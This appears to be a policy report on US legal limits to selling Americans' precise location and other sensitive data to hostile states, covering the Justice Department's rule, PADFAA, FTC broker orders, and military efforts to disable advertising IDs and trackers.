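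Some of the public evidence came from journalism, including the counts of phones at Büchel, Grafenwöhr and Ramstein. Datastream gave the reporters a fixed sample of the German data for free, hoping to sell them a subscription to a continuous stream. The Department mistakenly wrote that the reporters had bought the data and that it was a continuous stream. The data was therefore even easier to get than the Department thought, but less useful for tracking people live.

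Another example fits the rule poorly. The Department cited a report that bodyguards' use of a fitness app had revealed the movements of Biden, Trump and Kamala Harris, and wrote that the rule would stop adversaries from legally buying such data. But if anyone could see the bodyguards' routes online, as with the French naval officer's run, adversaries did not need to buy them. The rule also excludes data lawfully available to the public in widely distributed media.

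The Department argued that advances in AI by countries of concern amplify the threat, because AI and large-scale analytics help them exploit the data. It cited the National Intelligence Council's 2020 forecast about propaganda and the 2017 National Security Strategy, which predicted that risks would grow as rivals combined personal and commercial data with AI. The Department also treated the data as an input for building AI. It quoted a 2023 congressional committee report stating that the Chinese Communist Party wants data on Americans "to advance its AI goals", and a 2024 report to Congress on China's efforts to increase its supply of good data for AI.

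These documents assess what foreign governments want and could do. The passages the Department quoted from them don't describe an actual case of a state using AI to analyze Americans' commercial data. The Department also had classified sources, but wrote that the rule would be the same without them.

### Which data the rule covers

The definitions below come from eCFR's *Access to U.S. Sensitive Personal Data and Government-Related Data* (2025), the government's online text of the rule, current to 13 August 2026. Sensitive personal data means any kind of data in this table, or a combination of them. A dataset is "bulk", and so falls under the rule, if it covers more people or devices than the number in the last column.

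| Kind of data | What it includes | Bulk if it covers more than |
|---|---|---|
| Precise geolocation data | Past or present location of a person or device, to within 1,000 metres | 1,000 U.S. devices |
| Human genomic data | DNA sequences and genetic test results | 100 U.S. persons |
| Other human 'omic data | Large-scale analysis of a person's proteins, RNA or gene regulation | 1,000 U.S. persons |
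| Biometric identifiers | Facial images, fingerprints, voice prints and similar, used to recognise people | 1,000 U.S. persons |
| Personal health data | Conditions, treatment, prescriptions, logs of exercise habits | 10,000 U.S. persons |
| Personal financial data | Card and bank records, debts, credit reports | 10,000 U.S. persons |
| Covered personal identifiers | Linked identifiers, such as an advertising ID with an email address | 100,000 U.S. persons |

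The count includes all deals between the same American seller and the same foreign buyer over the previous 12 months. Four sales, each of data on 300 different phones, therefore count as 1,200 phones. If a file mixes several kinds of data, the lowest threshold among them applies. Data still counts if the seller removes names or encrypts the file.

The Department defended low thresholds partly by arguing that small samples can reveal a lot about a whole population. It cited Meta, which can use a list of 1,000 customers, with as few as 100 in one country, to find a "lookalike" audience of millions for an advertiser.

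The 1,000-metre limit is generous: even Android's approximate setting places a phone within an area of about 1.2 square miles, and a circle of that size has a radius of just under 1,000 metres. The law firm Pierson Ferdinand warns in *Bulk Data Transfer Rule Highlights Heightened Compliance Risks for Location Data* that the rule's definition differs significantly from the one in California's privacy law, which makes compliance harder.

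The threshold for location data is based on the number of U.S. devices, meaning devices "linked or linkable" to a U.S. person, wherever the devices are. Cars and fitness watches count as well as phones. U.S. persons include American citizens and permanent residents anywhere in the world, companies organised solely under American law, and anyone physically in the United States.

The word "linkable" could leave it unclear whether the rule covers some phones abroad. The rule's explanatory note does not treat identifiers as linkable if a buyer would need extra data from outside the deal to connect them to the same person. A phone that spends its nights in Ohio almost certainly belongs to someone in the United States, but one at Ramstein Air Base in Germany could belong to an American sergeant or a German electrician, and a file of bare advertising IDs would not show which. A seller might argue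 that such a phone is not a U.S. device, and the rule gives no example that settles the point.

### Who counts as a covered person, and what counts as a sale

A foreign company is a covered person if it has its main place of business in a country of concern, or is organised under that country's laws. It is also covered if countries of concern or other covered persons own at least half of it, directly or through other companies. A foreign individual is covered if they live mainly in a country of concern, or work for its government or for a covered company. Hong Kong and Macau count as China.

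The Attorney General can also designate others as covered persons, for example because they act for a country of concern. Without a designation, citizenship alone does not make someone a covered person. A Russian who lives in France and works for a French company is not covered, and a Chinese citizen living in Ohio is a U.S. person who must obey the rule. An American company with a Chinese parent is also a U.S. person.

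Data brokerage means selling data, licensing access to it, or making a similar commercial deal, when the recipient did not collect the data directly from the people it describes. The term covers more than the companies usually called data brokers. For example, a weather app's maker engages in data brokerage when it sells its users' locations to another company.

The rule also covers advertising auctions. In one of its examples, an American app maker breaks the rule by sending the IP addresses and advertising IDs of more than 100,000 American users' devices to an ad exchange in a country of concern within a year. If the app maker uses an American exchange that passes the data to advertisers based in China, the exchange breaks the rule rather than the app maker. An app maker also breaks the rule if it knowingly installs an SDK that sends bulk data to a Chinese-owned social media app for targeted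 advertising.

### Government staff and listed places

The thresholds do not apply to "government-related data," which includes precise geolocation data for any location inside the 736 areas on a published list. The rule covers even a single reading, whether or not the phone is a U.S. device. The Attorney General chose the areas because data from them could reveal information about federal sites or the people there.

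The list identifies each area only by a number and four corner coordinates. The invented phone's reading at the Pentagon falls inside at least two areas, 241 and 605. The areas vary greatly in size. Area 31 is a square in downtown Austin, Texas, about two metres on each side, so an ordinary GPS error could put a visitor outside it. Area 128 is more than 400 kilometres across and covers a large stretch of sea as well as Tallahassee and St Petersburg, Florida. Other areas include downtown Honolulu and San Antonio. A broker could easily check a file against the list with a short program, but the list also protects many people with no connection to the government.

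All the areas appear to be in the United States and its territories, including Guam and Puerto Rico. The German bases in the Datastream file would therefore be covered only by the ordinary threshold of 1,000 U.S. devices. Reporters found at most 189 phones at Büchel, so even if all of them belonged to Americans, a broker could sell their locations to a Chinese company without reaching the threshold.

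Government-related data also includes any sensitive personal data that a party to the deal markets as linked or linkable to current federal employees or contractors, those who left within the past two years, or former senior officials. These groups include military personnel, and the rule's examples of such marketing include "military personnel who like to read" and communities with close ties to a nearby base. A file labelled "Büchel Air Base" would probably qualify, but the same coordinates without a label might not.

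The lists that the Duke researchers bought also show that a seller's description can bring data under the rule. A list of names and home addresses is not normally sensitive personal data, because the rule excludes contact details linked only to other contact details. But if the seller describes the addresses as those of active-duty officers in a Maryland county, the description links them to something other than contact details, and the exclusion no longer applies. A broker that sold such a list, of any length, to a buyer in China today would break the rule. An old list of veterans could fall outside the definition of government-related data, because most of them left the government more than two years ago.

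### Prohibited and restricted transactions

The rule prohibits data brokerage with a country of concern or a covered person if it would give them bulk or government-related data. It also prohibits any covered transaction, including an employment or service contract, that would give them access to bulk human 'omic data.

Some of the rule's examples of prohibited transactions concern AI. An American company that runs self-driving cars may not license the cars' bulk location data to its parent in a country of concern to help the parent develop AI. An American subsidiary may not sell access to a chatbot to its parent in a country of concern if it knows, or should know, that the chatbot can reproduce the bulk health data it was trained on. The same reasoning would apply to a model that was trained on phone location data and could reproduce the phone users' movements.

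Service contracts, employment and investments are usually restricted transactions, which are legal if the American party meets security requirements. For example, an American app company may pay a Chinese company to store its users' locations only if it meets those requirements. The federal Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency wrote the requirements, which combine ordinary protection of a company's systems with measures such as masking and encryption, meant to keep covered persons from seeing usable data. A company cannot substitute its own safeguards. The restrictions do not cover small passive investments, such as publicly traded shares that give the investor a stake of less than 10% and no special influence.

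Companies that make restricted deals must record what data is involved, who the other party is, and how that party will use the data. They must also check their vendors' identities, get an independent audit every year, and keep records for at least ten years.

The rule doesn't require an equivalent programme of checks from brokers that make only ordinary sales. Its prohibition covers a seller that acts "knowingly", which includes one that reasonably should have known. A broker that asks no questions, like several in the Duke study, takes a legal risk, but the rule doesn't specify which questions to ask.

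Since October 2025, American companies that reject a prohibited data brokerage deal have had to report the offer to the Justice Department within 14 days. These reports could give officials their first systematic view of who tries to buy this data, if sellers recognise who the buyers are.

### What the rule exempts

The exemptions are mostly for ordinary business and official duties. An American online marketplace can send a customer's address and payment details to a merchant in China because the merchant needs them to fulfil the order. A phone company can exchange data with a Chinese network so that its customers' phones work there, but it cannot sell their location data in bulk to a covered person for advertising. Companies may also share data with their own subsidiaries in countries of concern for payroll, customer support and similar tasks.

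Other exemptions cover travel, personal communications, deals that federal law or international agreements require, medical research and drug approvals, and investments already subject to certain government security agreements. The US government's own business is also exempt, including work by its contractors and grantees.

The act that authorizes the rule also protects the exchange of "information or informational materials", such as books, films and news. The Department limits this protection to expressive material, so a broker can't use it to sell a table of coordinates.

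### Four sales

**An American broker sells a Chinese company the locations of 900 American phones, all recorded far from any listed area.** The buyer is a covered person, but the data is not bulk, so the sale is legal if the broker does not market the phones as belonging to government staff. If the broker sold the same buyer the locations of another 101 American phones within 12 months, the total would pass 1,000 and the rule would apply. A single reading from a listed area, such as one from a trip to Tallahassee, would also make the file unlawful to sell to this buyer. At the price of the Swiss experiment, AI agents could try to name the owners of all 900 phones for about $2,000.

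Selling the same company the locations of 50 phones seen at a listed base is prohibited, because precise locations inside a listed area are government-related data at any volume. If the seller deleted the readings from the base and kept the phones' other stops, including their owners' homes, the remaining data would be below the threshold and might not count as government-related. But the rule also prohibits any transaction with the purpose of evading it, so the sale would still be illegal if the seller deleted the readings for that reason.

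The locations of 5,000 phones count as bulk data. An American company may sell them to a Singapore broker that is not a covered person and has no ties to a country of concern, but only if the contract forbids the broker to sell or license the same data to a country of concern or a covered person. The seller must also report any known or suspected breach within 14 days. The contract does not have to stop the broker from selling to a company in, say, Turkey. The rule does not require the seller to audit the broker, so a hidden breach could go unreported.

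The rule's main prohibition binds only U.S. persons, so it does not cover a foreign broker that sells Americans' location data to Iran with no American party involved. The rule could reach the broker if it had caused an American's violation or conspired to evade the rule, for instance by arranging in advance to get the data from an American seller for Iran. An American manager at the foreign company who approved the sale would be in breach, because the rule prohibits U.S. persons from knowingly directing such deals. If the broker acted for Iran, the Attorney General could designate it as a covered person, which would cut it off from American sellers in future, but none of these measures would recover the data already sold.

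### Objections and costs

The Department received 64 timely comments on its outline and 75 on the draft rule. Some commenters wanted the rule to focus on whether data could identify people. The Department answered that anonymised data is rarely truly anonymous, because a buyer can combine datasets, and that even anonymous records can reveal a pattern of life. The readings from Büchel, which had no names attached, support the point about patterns of life.

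Other commenters wanted an exemption for people who agree to the sale of their data to a country of concern, but the final rule has none. When the Department of Justice rejected a related proposal to borrow definitions from privacy law, it explained that privacy law protects individuals, while the rule deals with risks that fall on everyone. This is also a good reason to refuse a consent exemption. A soldier can accept the risk of being followed home, but the same phone helps reveal the movements of the rest of the unit, and the soldier cannot accept that risk for them.

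The Department also rejected the suggestion that the rule should deal mainly with sales, because countries of concern seek data through vendors, employees and investments as well. Some commenters objected that the rule conflicts with American support for free flows of data between countries. The Department answered that the rule restricts only commercial deals that pose an unacceptable security risk.

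Some businesses predicted that the rule would harm their industries. The Department objected that these businesses had not identified specific deals the rule would affect, or explained why they couldn't move those deals to other countries. It also refused to extend the 31-day comment period on the draft, arguing that the threat was urgent and that the public had already had time to comment on the outline.

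The rule legally qualifies as a "major rule", meaning it is likely to affect the economy by at least $100 million a year or to do serious harm in other ways, such as by raising prices sharply. The heaviest continuing duties, such as annual audits, fall on companies that hire, contract with or take investment from covered persons. A broker that stops selling to countries of concern avoids those duties, but still has to identify its foreign customers and change its contracts with them.

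The Department wrote that it might expand the rule to cover data scraping (using software to collect information from websites in bulk) and access through service providers linked to hostile states.

### Penalties and the record to December 2026

The rule's text sets the maximum civil penalty at $368,136 or twice the value of the deal, whichever is greater. Pierson Ferdinand gives the fixed amount as $377,700, probably because the government adjusts it for inflation. Using the text's figures, the maximum rises with the deal's value only above about $184,000, slightly more than the roughly $168,000 price of a year's Datastream subscription. Someone who breaks the rule wilfully can face a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

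No enforcement case appears to be public as of December 2026. The class action against Google is a private lawsuit. In May 2026, the Department's web page for the programme listed guidance but no cases, licences, advisory opinions or designated persons. The only amendment listed was a correction published on 18 April 2025, and the Department had last updated its answers to common questions in September 2025.

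This silence does not show that companies are obeying the rule or that the Department is ignoring violations, because investigations can stay secret for a long time and the civil leniency period ended only in July 2025. A company may also have an undisclosed licence for an otherwise prohibited deal, or an undisclosed advisory opinion on how the Department would treat one, since the rule does not require the Department to publish either.

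The Justice Department must publish the names of the people and companies it designates as covered persons in the Federal Register, the government's official journal. In April 2025 it signalled that it would soon start adding names to its list, according to the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke. Until it does, an American broker has to work out for itself whether a foreign customer is a front for one of the six governments.

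## Where can the data still get through?

The Data Security Program mainly binds Americans, and for most data it applies only above certain volumes. A foreign state could still buy from a foreign broker, go through a third country or a front company, keep its purchases small, or steal the files. A second federal law, the Protecting Americans' Data from Foreign Adversaries Act (PADFAA), covers some of these routes. Congress passed it in April 2024, and it took effect that June.

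### What the 2024 act bans

PADFAA bars data brokers from supplying sensitive data about people living in the United States to China, Iran, North Korea or Russia, or to anyone those countries control. The ban, in the U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*, covers sales, rentals, licences, trades and any other way of giving access. Sensitive data includes precise locations, health, income, religion, private messages, browsing over time, and anything that reveals someone is in the armed forces.

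| | PADFAA | Data Security Program |
|---|---|---|
| Who must obey | Companies that trade in data they did not collect directly from the people it describes | All U.S. persons |
| Barred countries | China, Iran, North Korea, Russia | The same four, plus Cuba and Venezuela |
| Foreign ownership that rules out a buyer | 20% | 50% |
| Smallest sale of locations covered | One person's | More than 1,000 phones, or any amount of government-related data |
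| A location is precise if accurate to within | 1,850 feet (about 560 metres) | 1,000 metres |
| People protected | Individuals "residing in the United States" | U.S. persons anywhere |
| Enforcer | FTC | Justice Department |

PADFAA is stricter about ownership than the Justice Department's rule. If Chinese investors hold 30% of a Singapore company, PADFAA bars American brokers from selling it anyone's location data, but the company is not automatically a covered person under the Justice Department's rule. PADFAA also bars sales to any buyer that takes direction from a person or company based in one of the four countries, whoever owns the buyer.

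PADFAA covers a narrower range of sellers than the Justice Department's rule. It applies only to data brokers, while the rule can affect multinational companies that move data between their own affiliates, according to Privacy World's *Transferring U.S. Data Overseas* (2025). PADFAA doesn't cover a weather app's maker that sells its users' locations to a company in Shanghai, because the maker collected the data directly from them. The act also exempts news publishers, service providers, and companies whose product is something other than the data.

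PADFAA does not define "residing", so it may not cover troops stationed abroad. A sergeant on a three-year posting to Ramstein lives in Germany but probably keeps a legal residence in an American state for voting and taxes. The FTC could argue that the act protects the sergeant, and a broker could argue that it does not.

### What the FTC has done with it

*US FTC probes data brokers' international commerce* (Swift, 2025) reported in April that the FTC was investigating several brokers for possible violations. The agency had announced no action by July, according to Morrison Foerster's *FTC Looks to Leverage PADFAA Enforcement*. Just Security, a national security law site, criticised the delay in *The FTC's Concerning Inaction on a New Data Protection Law*.

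Just Security's *Before Enforcing the New Foreign Data Law (PADFAA)*, a reply to such criticism, blamed Congress. The House committee that handled the bill oversees the FTC but not the Justice Department, so it gave enforcement to the FTC to keep control of the bill. The FTC has fewer than 1,200 staff, few of them with security clearances, and it can't make intelligence agencies share what they know about a foreign company. These limits explain well why the FTC would struggle to unmask a front company, but they explain less about direct sales, because the FTC doesn't need classified intelligence to interpret an invoice with a Beijing address.

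PADFAA's ban doesn't mention knowledge, and the reply also warned that it could therefore punish a company that had no way of knowing who owned its customer. But the FTC Act provision that the agency cites for fines applies only to a company that knew, or should fairly be taken to have known, that its conduct was illegal. The reply also seems mistaken in its example of a retailer that shares loyalty card data with a partly Chinese-owned firm, since a retailer that collected the data from its own customers is not a data broker under PADFAA.

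On 9 February 2026 the agency wrote to 13 brokers, urging them to review their practices. It told them that it had found them offering information on whether people were in the armed forces, and that fines could reach $53,088 per violation (FTC, 2026, template letter). If a court counted each person as a separate violation, selling a list of 5,000 troops, which cost the Duke team about $1,000, could bring a fine of up to $265 million.

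The FTC's letters do not show that any of the 13 brokers sold data to a hostile state. The FTC wrote that receiving a letter did not imply illegal conduct, and PADFAA lets brokers sell the same lists to ordinary American customers. No enforcement case under the act appears to be public as of December 2026.

### Orders against location brokers

The FTC has done more with its older power over unfair and deceptive business practices, which it has used to reach settlements with several location-data brokers, though the settlements differ in how they treat military sites.

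| Company | Order | Are military sites on the list of protected places? | Terms that could hinder a foreign buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| X-Mode, now Outlogic | 2024 | No | Must have procedures to stop buyers from using the data to identify or locate a specific person |
| Gravy Analytics and its subsidiary Venntel | January 2025 | Yes, in the United States | Must mark its data to detect resale, and assess each buyer's compliance every year |
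| Mobilewalla | January 2025 | Yes | May not collect data from advertising auctions except to take part in them |
| Kochava | May 2026 | Yes, in the United States, along with federal law enforcement sites | Must report buyers that share the data in breach of contract |

The FTC required X-Mode to check that its suppliers had users' informed consent, but the order's list of protected places included clinics and union offices and left out military bases (quoted in the Yale Journal on Regulation's *FTC's Kochava Settlement Advances Data Privacy Enforcement*). The agency added bases when it finalised the Gravy order (FTC, 2025) and the Mobilewalla order. In the Mobilewalla case, Khan and colleagues also called the advertising data a major threat to national security. Proskauer's *FTC Remains on the Location Data Beat* (2026) describes the Kochava settlement, which ended a lawsuit begun in 2022,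 as broadly similar to the earlier ones but perhaps somewhat weaker.

The Gravy order restricts data by place, which leaves gaps. Gravy had to compile its own list of sensitive sites, and the order's definition covers only sites in the US, so the order would not stop the company from selling readings from Ramstein Air Base in Germany. Data that federal agencies use for national security is exempt. Once Gravy has removed a phone's readings on a base, it may also keep selling the phone's other locations. If the remaining readings stop near the main gate at 7:45 every weekday and resume there at 16:40, they still suggest where the owner works. Sherman makes a related point about counts of phones, where an unusual lack of activity can suggest that a site is sensitive.

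### Foreign brokers, third countries and front companies

The Justice Department's main prohibition does not cover a broker in Dubai that sells Americans' locations to Iran without any American involvement. PADFAA might, because its definition of a data broker is not limited to American companies and the FTC has some authority over foreign conduct that harms people in the United States. But the FTC would have difficulty collecting a fine from a company with no American office or bank account. Such a sale would most likely be discovered through intelligence on the buyer, or by a reporter or investigator posing as a customer.

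The Code of Federal Regulations' *Other prohibited data-brokerage transactions involving potential onward transfer* relies on a no-resale contract between the American seller and its foreign customer to prevent resale through third countries. The Justice Department's sample clause, reproduced in Corporate Compliance Insights' *What DOJ Expects From Bulk Data Transfer Compliance Program*, gives the customer a revocable, non-transferable licence. It also covers cases where the customer knows or suspects that a country of concern has obtained the data. Detection is therefore left largely to the customer, which has the most to lose from an honest report.

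The Gravy order has a better tool, requiring the company to use techniques such as "seeding", which means planting invented records in a file before selling it. If Gravy plants different records in each customer's copy, and the ones planted for a Singapore customer later turn up in a Turkish broker's product, Gravy knows who resold them. The Justice Department's rule does not require seeding by every broker, though it could. Seeding works only if someone friendly sees the resold file, so it would catch a reseller that advertises widely but probably not one that makes a single private sale to an intelligence service.

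Kochava must tell consumers which companies bought their precise locations if they ask, according to Willkie (2026). A soldier could use that right to identify Kochava's direct buyers, but not any companies those buyers resold the data to.

Both laws prohibit sales to a front company if a barred government is behind it, but such fronts are hard to detect. A broker that is fooled has nothing to report, so the Justice Department's new reports on rejected deals would cover only the fronts that brokers turned away. American intelligence agencies might learn of a front by spying on the foreign intelligence service that runs it, but a public warning to brokers could reveal how they knew. The Attorney General can add a front to the list of covered persons, which would at least warn every American seller at once.

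### Small sales

PADFAA closes much of the gap below the Justice Department's thresholds because it bars brokers from selling a Chinese company the precise location of even one person living in the United States. The Justice Department's rule would allow the sale of 900 phones' locations, but PADFAA makes that sale illegal if the seller is a broker.

An app maker can still legally sell its own users' data to a Chinese company if the sale stays within the Justice Department's threshold and the file holds no government-related data. The department counts each pair of buyer and seller separately, so a Chinese company could buy the locations of 1,000 phones from each of ten unconnected app makers and hold data on up to 10,000 phones. If the buyer had split its order to get around the threshold, the deals might count as evasion, but the individual sellers could not see the pattern and would have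 no duty to report a lawful sale.

Americans abroad have less protection. A broker might break neither law by selling a Chinese company the locations of the few phones found at Büchel Air Base in Germany, if it did not mention the base and a court decided that troops stationed there do not reside in the United States.

### Data gathered in Europe

European companies can collect the locations of American phones in Germany and sell the data without an American broker. The main legal protection is then the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law since 2018, which protects people in the EU whatever their nationality, including American troops at Ramstein. It requires companies to have a legal basis, such as consent, for using personal data, and limits them to the purposes they stated when they collected it. For example, a soldier who let a weather app use the phone's location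 for forecasts and advertising did not agree to let a broker give it to strangers.

In 2025, seven years after the GDPR took effect, reporters were still getting free samples of location data from phones at NATO's headquarters. This is partly because the law relies heavily on consent. An app's consent screen gives companies that later receive the data a reason to treat it as lawful, and few of them check what the user saw. People can ask a company what data it holds on them, but only if they know the company exists.

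Enforcement is also divided between national authorities. The Datastream file involved phones in Germany, a broker in Florida and an alleged supplier in Lithuania. Lithuania's regulator had opened no investigation by early 2025. The GDPR applies to foreign companies that track people in the EU, but a European regulator can do little to enforce it against a company with no office or assets there.

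In his CSIS commentary, Sherman adds that privacy regulators concentrate on consumers, while security officials tend to see consumer privacy as someone else's job. He considers the GDPR insufficient, mainly because of the disputed Lithuanian sale, though the samples that reporters kept receiving are better evidence of this. In 2026 Germany's domestic intelligence agency, the BfV, warned defence companies that foreign intelligence services could get enough location data to work out their employees' homes and commutes.

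### Data already sold, and stolen data

No American or European law can make a foreign intelligence service delete a file it already has. PADFAA took effect in June 2024 and most of the Justice Department's rule in April 2025, so neither covers earlier sales, such as the sales of GM's location data from 2018 onwards or of the 2023 German data.

The FTC tried to limit the damage in its case against Gravy, which claimed to process more than 17 billion signals a day from about a billion devices. It required Gravy to delete its old location data, unless the company made the data harmless or had users' consent, and to tell customers from the previous three years that the same requirement applied to the data they had received. An honest American retailer might comply, but a front company would ignore the notice without anyone finding out.

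Data theft is a crime under many laws, but the rules on data sales do little to prevent it. News of the Gravy breach came only days before the FTC finalized its order against the company, according to Hunton's *FTC Finalizes Orders Against Data Brokers Over Sensitive Location Data*. Gravy learned of the intrusion from the intruder, but a foreign intelligence service would have had no reason to announce itself.

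The most dependable protection is for brokers to keep less data. The X-Mode order let the company keep data only as long as its stated purpose required, and banned indefinite storage. According to the Yale Journal on Regulation, the Kochava order requires a published deletion schedule but omits both limits. Kochava could therefore hold more data for a thief to take.

### Limits on sales to anyone

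Phone companies must already protect their customers' locations from any unauthorised buyer, foreign or American. They used to sell location data to intermediaries, which resold it to other businesses. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates them, investigated after news reports revealed abuses in 2018. In 2024 it fined T-Mobile about $80 million, AT&T $57 million, Verizon $47 million and Sprint $12 million.

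The carriers paid their fines, then argued in court that the FCC had violated their right to a jury trial. One appeals court agreed with AT&T and threw out its fine, while two others upheld the rest. On 4 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 for the FCC (Congressional Research Service, *FCC v. AT&T*, 2026). The Court reasoned that an FCC fine is not binding by itself. A company can refuse to pay, and to collect, the Justice Department must sue within five years and prove the case to a jury from the beginning.

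The ruling preserves the FCC's power to penalise phone companies for selling locations, but it may encourage them to refuse to pay and wait for a trial that the Justice Department might not have the resources to bring. Enforcement can also be slow, and in this case eight years passed between the news reports and the final ruling. The phone companies' duty does not extend to app makers or advertising companies, which supply much of the location data on the market.

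California has taken a different approach by letting residents ask data brokers to delete their data. Its state platform opened on 1 January 2026, and brokers had to begin processing requests on 1 August, according to Venable's *Data Brokers and Their Partners Navigate New Compliance Regimes* (2026). The platform depends on brokers registering with the state, and the regulator began the year by settling with two companies that allegedly hadn't registered. A deleted record can't be stolen or sold to any buyer. But a soldier has to make the request, a broker with only advertising IDs may be unable to match the request to a phone, and buyers keep the copies they already have.

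Congress has debated general privacy bills for years, including the American Data Privacy and Protection Act and the American Privacy Rights Act, but passed neither. Marco Rubio, then a senator, co-sponsored a narrower bill in 2022 to restrict sales of data on military personnel. In 2026, Sherman still described the country's lack of privacy laws as disastrous for national security.

### Bar certain countries, or limit the trade itself?

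The best argument for barring certain countries is that it targets the buyers most likely to harm Americans and leaves everyone else alone, so city planners can keep buying traffic data and advertising can keep paying for free apps. It is also achievable, since the Justice Department's rule took effect less than 14 months after Biden's order, while general privacy bills have stalled for years. The rule also covers access through investors, employees and vendors, which a ban on sales would miss.

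Many businesses think even this approach goes too far. The PADFAA reply on Just Security argues that companies can't trace the ownership of every foreign partner, and that a company could follow the Justice Department's rule and still break the act. It proposes that the government publish lists of forbidden buyers, which would cut the cost of compliance. But a foreign intelligence service would also learn from those lists which of its fronts to abandon.

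Others worry about trade. A lawyer quoted in MLex's *New US foreign-adversary data protection law represents shift in emphasis* said, "The US has always advocated for free flow of data". American technology companies depend on moving data across borders, and other governments could cite the American rules to justify their own restrictions.

One argument for limiting sales to all buyers is that it is hard to know who a buyer is. If selling a phone's precise movements were illegal regardless of the buyer, an investigator would only need to prove that a sale took place, and a front company in Singapore would gain nothing by hiding its owner. Sherman adds that lists of protected people and places are easy to get around, because a foreign service can follow an officer's spouse or children, or watch where the officer goes after work. The Yale Journal on Regulation article makes the same point about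 stalkers, who can learn a victim's routine from visits to a coffee shop. It favours limits on collection as well as sale, which would also leave less data for thieves to steal.

General limits would have greater drawbacks. App makers would lose income, and companies that use phone data to choose shop sites or plan roads would need a substitute. US intelligence agencies would lose a source that they call invaluable. General limits might also fail to stop the trade, since Europe's broad law, the GDPR, has not stopped it there. But the GDPR allows many uses of location data with consent, and consent is hard to check at each step. A flat ban on selling device-level locations would be narrower and easier to enforce.

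I think the argument for a general limit is stronger for precise location data, because most of the remaining routes depend on an ordinary sale at some point. Companies could still sell hourly counts of phones in an area, though counts for military sites would need separate protection. The country rules would still be needed for apps and vendors that collect the data themselves, such as Huawei through its advertising SDK. Sherman also wants both, with national security controls added to a privacy law that protects everyone.

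## Can the armed forces keep their people out of the data?

The Pentagon can reduce the data its people's devices send to the commercial market, but it can't shut that market down. It has the most control over the phones and computers it issues. It can also give orders about the personal phones that troops carry on duty, although it has trouble checking that they comply. It has very little control over the phones of their spouses and children.

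### Removing the advertising ID

Anyone can remove a phone's advertising ID in the settings. According to Shelton's *Ad-based location tracking data is a hazard to everyone, including the Pentagon*, an iPhone user does this by turning off the option that lets apps ask to track, and an Android user does it by deleting the ID. An employer that manages its phones from a central server can make the change on all of them at once and stop users from reversing it.

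If the owner of the invented phone at the Pentagon had done this, the weather app and the game could each still send the phone's position to a broker, but the two sets of records would no longer share a number. Zach Edwards, the analyst who reviewed the Gravy files, told Reuters that removing the ID would essentially keep military phones out of many vendors' bulk sales, but that apps might still allow tracking in more complicated ways, such as combining technical details of the phone with network or location data (Satter, 2026, *US military turns off ad trackers on devices*).

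The phone's routine can still link the two sets of records, as it can after a reset. But that takes more work than matching a number, and a file with few rows per phone may not cover enough nights to show the routine.

### Central Command's phones

Central Command issued a policy on the location features of devices on 4 December 2025. It tells personnel to turn off location when they don't need it, review the privacy settings of their phones and apps, and limit what they share in public. The restrictions tighten as the command raises its alert level. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, its commander ordered the highest level, which imposed the strictest location controls across the region.

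In the written answers that Senator Wyden's office published, the command said that troops in the region could still have and use personal smartphones. It also acknowledged that turning off location on a commercial product does not always turn it off completely.

Wyden's staff had asked whether all issued phones were set to disable the advertising ID. The command answered "Yes" because its server had switched off personalised advertising, but added that a second setting, "Ad Targeting Information", was still on and that users could change it. The Pentagon's IT agency was testing a way to turn that setting off. Wyden and the other lawmakers concluded that the ID was still active. Switching off personalised advertising changes which ads a user sees, but it doesn't necessarily stop the phone from sending the ID.

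The command could not yet turn location services off completely on its issued phones either. It was moving the phones to a new server that would allow this, and expected to finish by 6 May, more than nine weeks into the war. Turning location services off stops apps from getting a position from the phone's satellite receiver, but the phone can still be located roughly through cell towers and its IP address. The user also loses maps and other features that need a position.

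### What the services told Wyden

In July and August 2026, the Army, Navy, Special Operations Command and Air Force confirmed in writing that they had disabled the advertising ID. The Office of Senator Ron Wyden (2026) published all four letters. The Army's dates in this table come from its statement to Reuters.

| Service | Date of letter | Devices covered | When the change was made |
|---|---|---|---|
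| Army | 8 July | Issued Windows, Android and Apple devices; managed work apps | Windows before 2021; phones and tablets since at least February 2026 |
| Navy, including the Marine Corps | 22 July | Issued devices and managed work apps | Not given |
| Special Operations Command | 28 July | Managed Android and Apple devices; Windows computers | "Recently" for Windows; not given for the rest |
| Air Force | 18 August | iPhones, iPads, Android and Windows devices | 23–27 July for Android and Windows; not given for Apple |

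The Army's date is hard to reconcile with Central Command's answer in April, since many of the troops in the region are soldiers. The Army told Reuters that its phones had the ID disabled "by default", but users may have been able to turn it back on. Central Command's phones may also have been on a different server from the Army's.

None of the letters mentions location services or says whether anyone had recorded a phone's traffic to check that the change worked. That check matters because EFF's test of two Android apps found one advertising company's code sending precise locations that the company's own guidance had ruled out. The letters also don't cover the rest of the Pentagon, including other regional commands and agencies such as the Defense Intelligence Agency.

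The largest omission is personal phones. The Army and Navy wrote that they disable the advertising ID in managed apps, which lets them offer their people more flexibility. These settings apply to the work apps on a phone, so if a soldier uses a personal phone for work email, they would not stop a game on the same phone from reading the ID.

### Trackers on the Army's own network

Computers leak data too, mostly through code in web pages that notifies another company of each visit. In *Tracking The Trackers*, Master, Fox and colleagues (2025) measured this for the Army Cyber Institute, a research centre at West Point. They took the 1,000 internet addresses that users of the Army's unclassified network in the continental United States requested most in February and March 2024, and looked each one up in a public database of trackers.

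They found that 212 of the 1,000 were pure tracker domains, which exist only to receive data about users. Another 104 were ordinary websites containing tracking code. Nearly half of the tracker domains were for site analytics, such as counting clicks, and about 27% for advertising. Adobe, which also sells software to the military, ran more than a third of them. One belonged to TikTok, even though the law bans the TikTok app from government devices.

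A second sample, from November and December 2024, had slightly fewer tracker domains, 192. It also included request counts, and those domains accounted for about 957 million of the 2.29 billion requests, or 42%. One page can contact several trackers, which probably explains some of the difference.

The Army already had a tool that could have blocked much of this. It opens a website in an isolated environment in the cloud and passes the result to the user's browser, and in its strictest mode it strips out the tracking code. Network managers can exempt sites that don't work properly this way, and all 1,000 addresses in the first sample were exempt. The report made six recommendations:

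1. Stop exempting tracker domains from isolation.
2. Put the most-used websites that contain tracking code into the strictest isolation mode.
3. Review the default browser settings on Army computers so that they block trackers, cookies that follow users between sites, and unnecessary scripts.
4. Add "Advertising" and "Tracking" to the content categories in Pentagon policy, so that network managers can identify such sites easily.
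5. Write software contracts that keep data collection to the minimum, leave the government in control of the data and restrict its transfer to others.
6. Teach troops and civilian staff about commercial tracking and data brokers.

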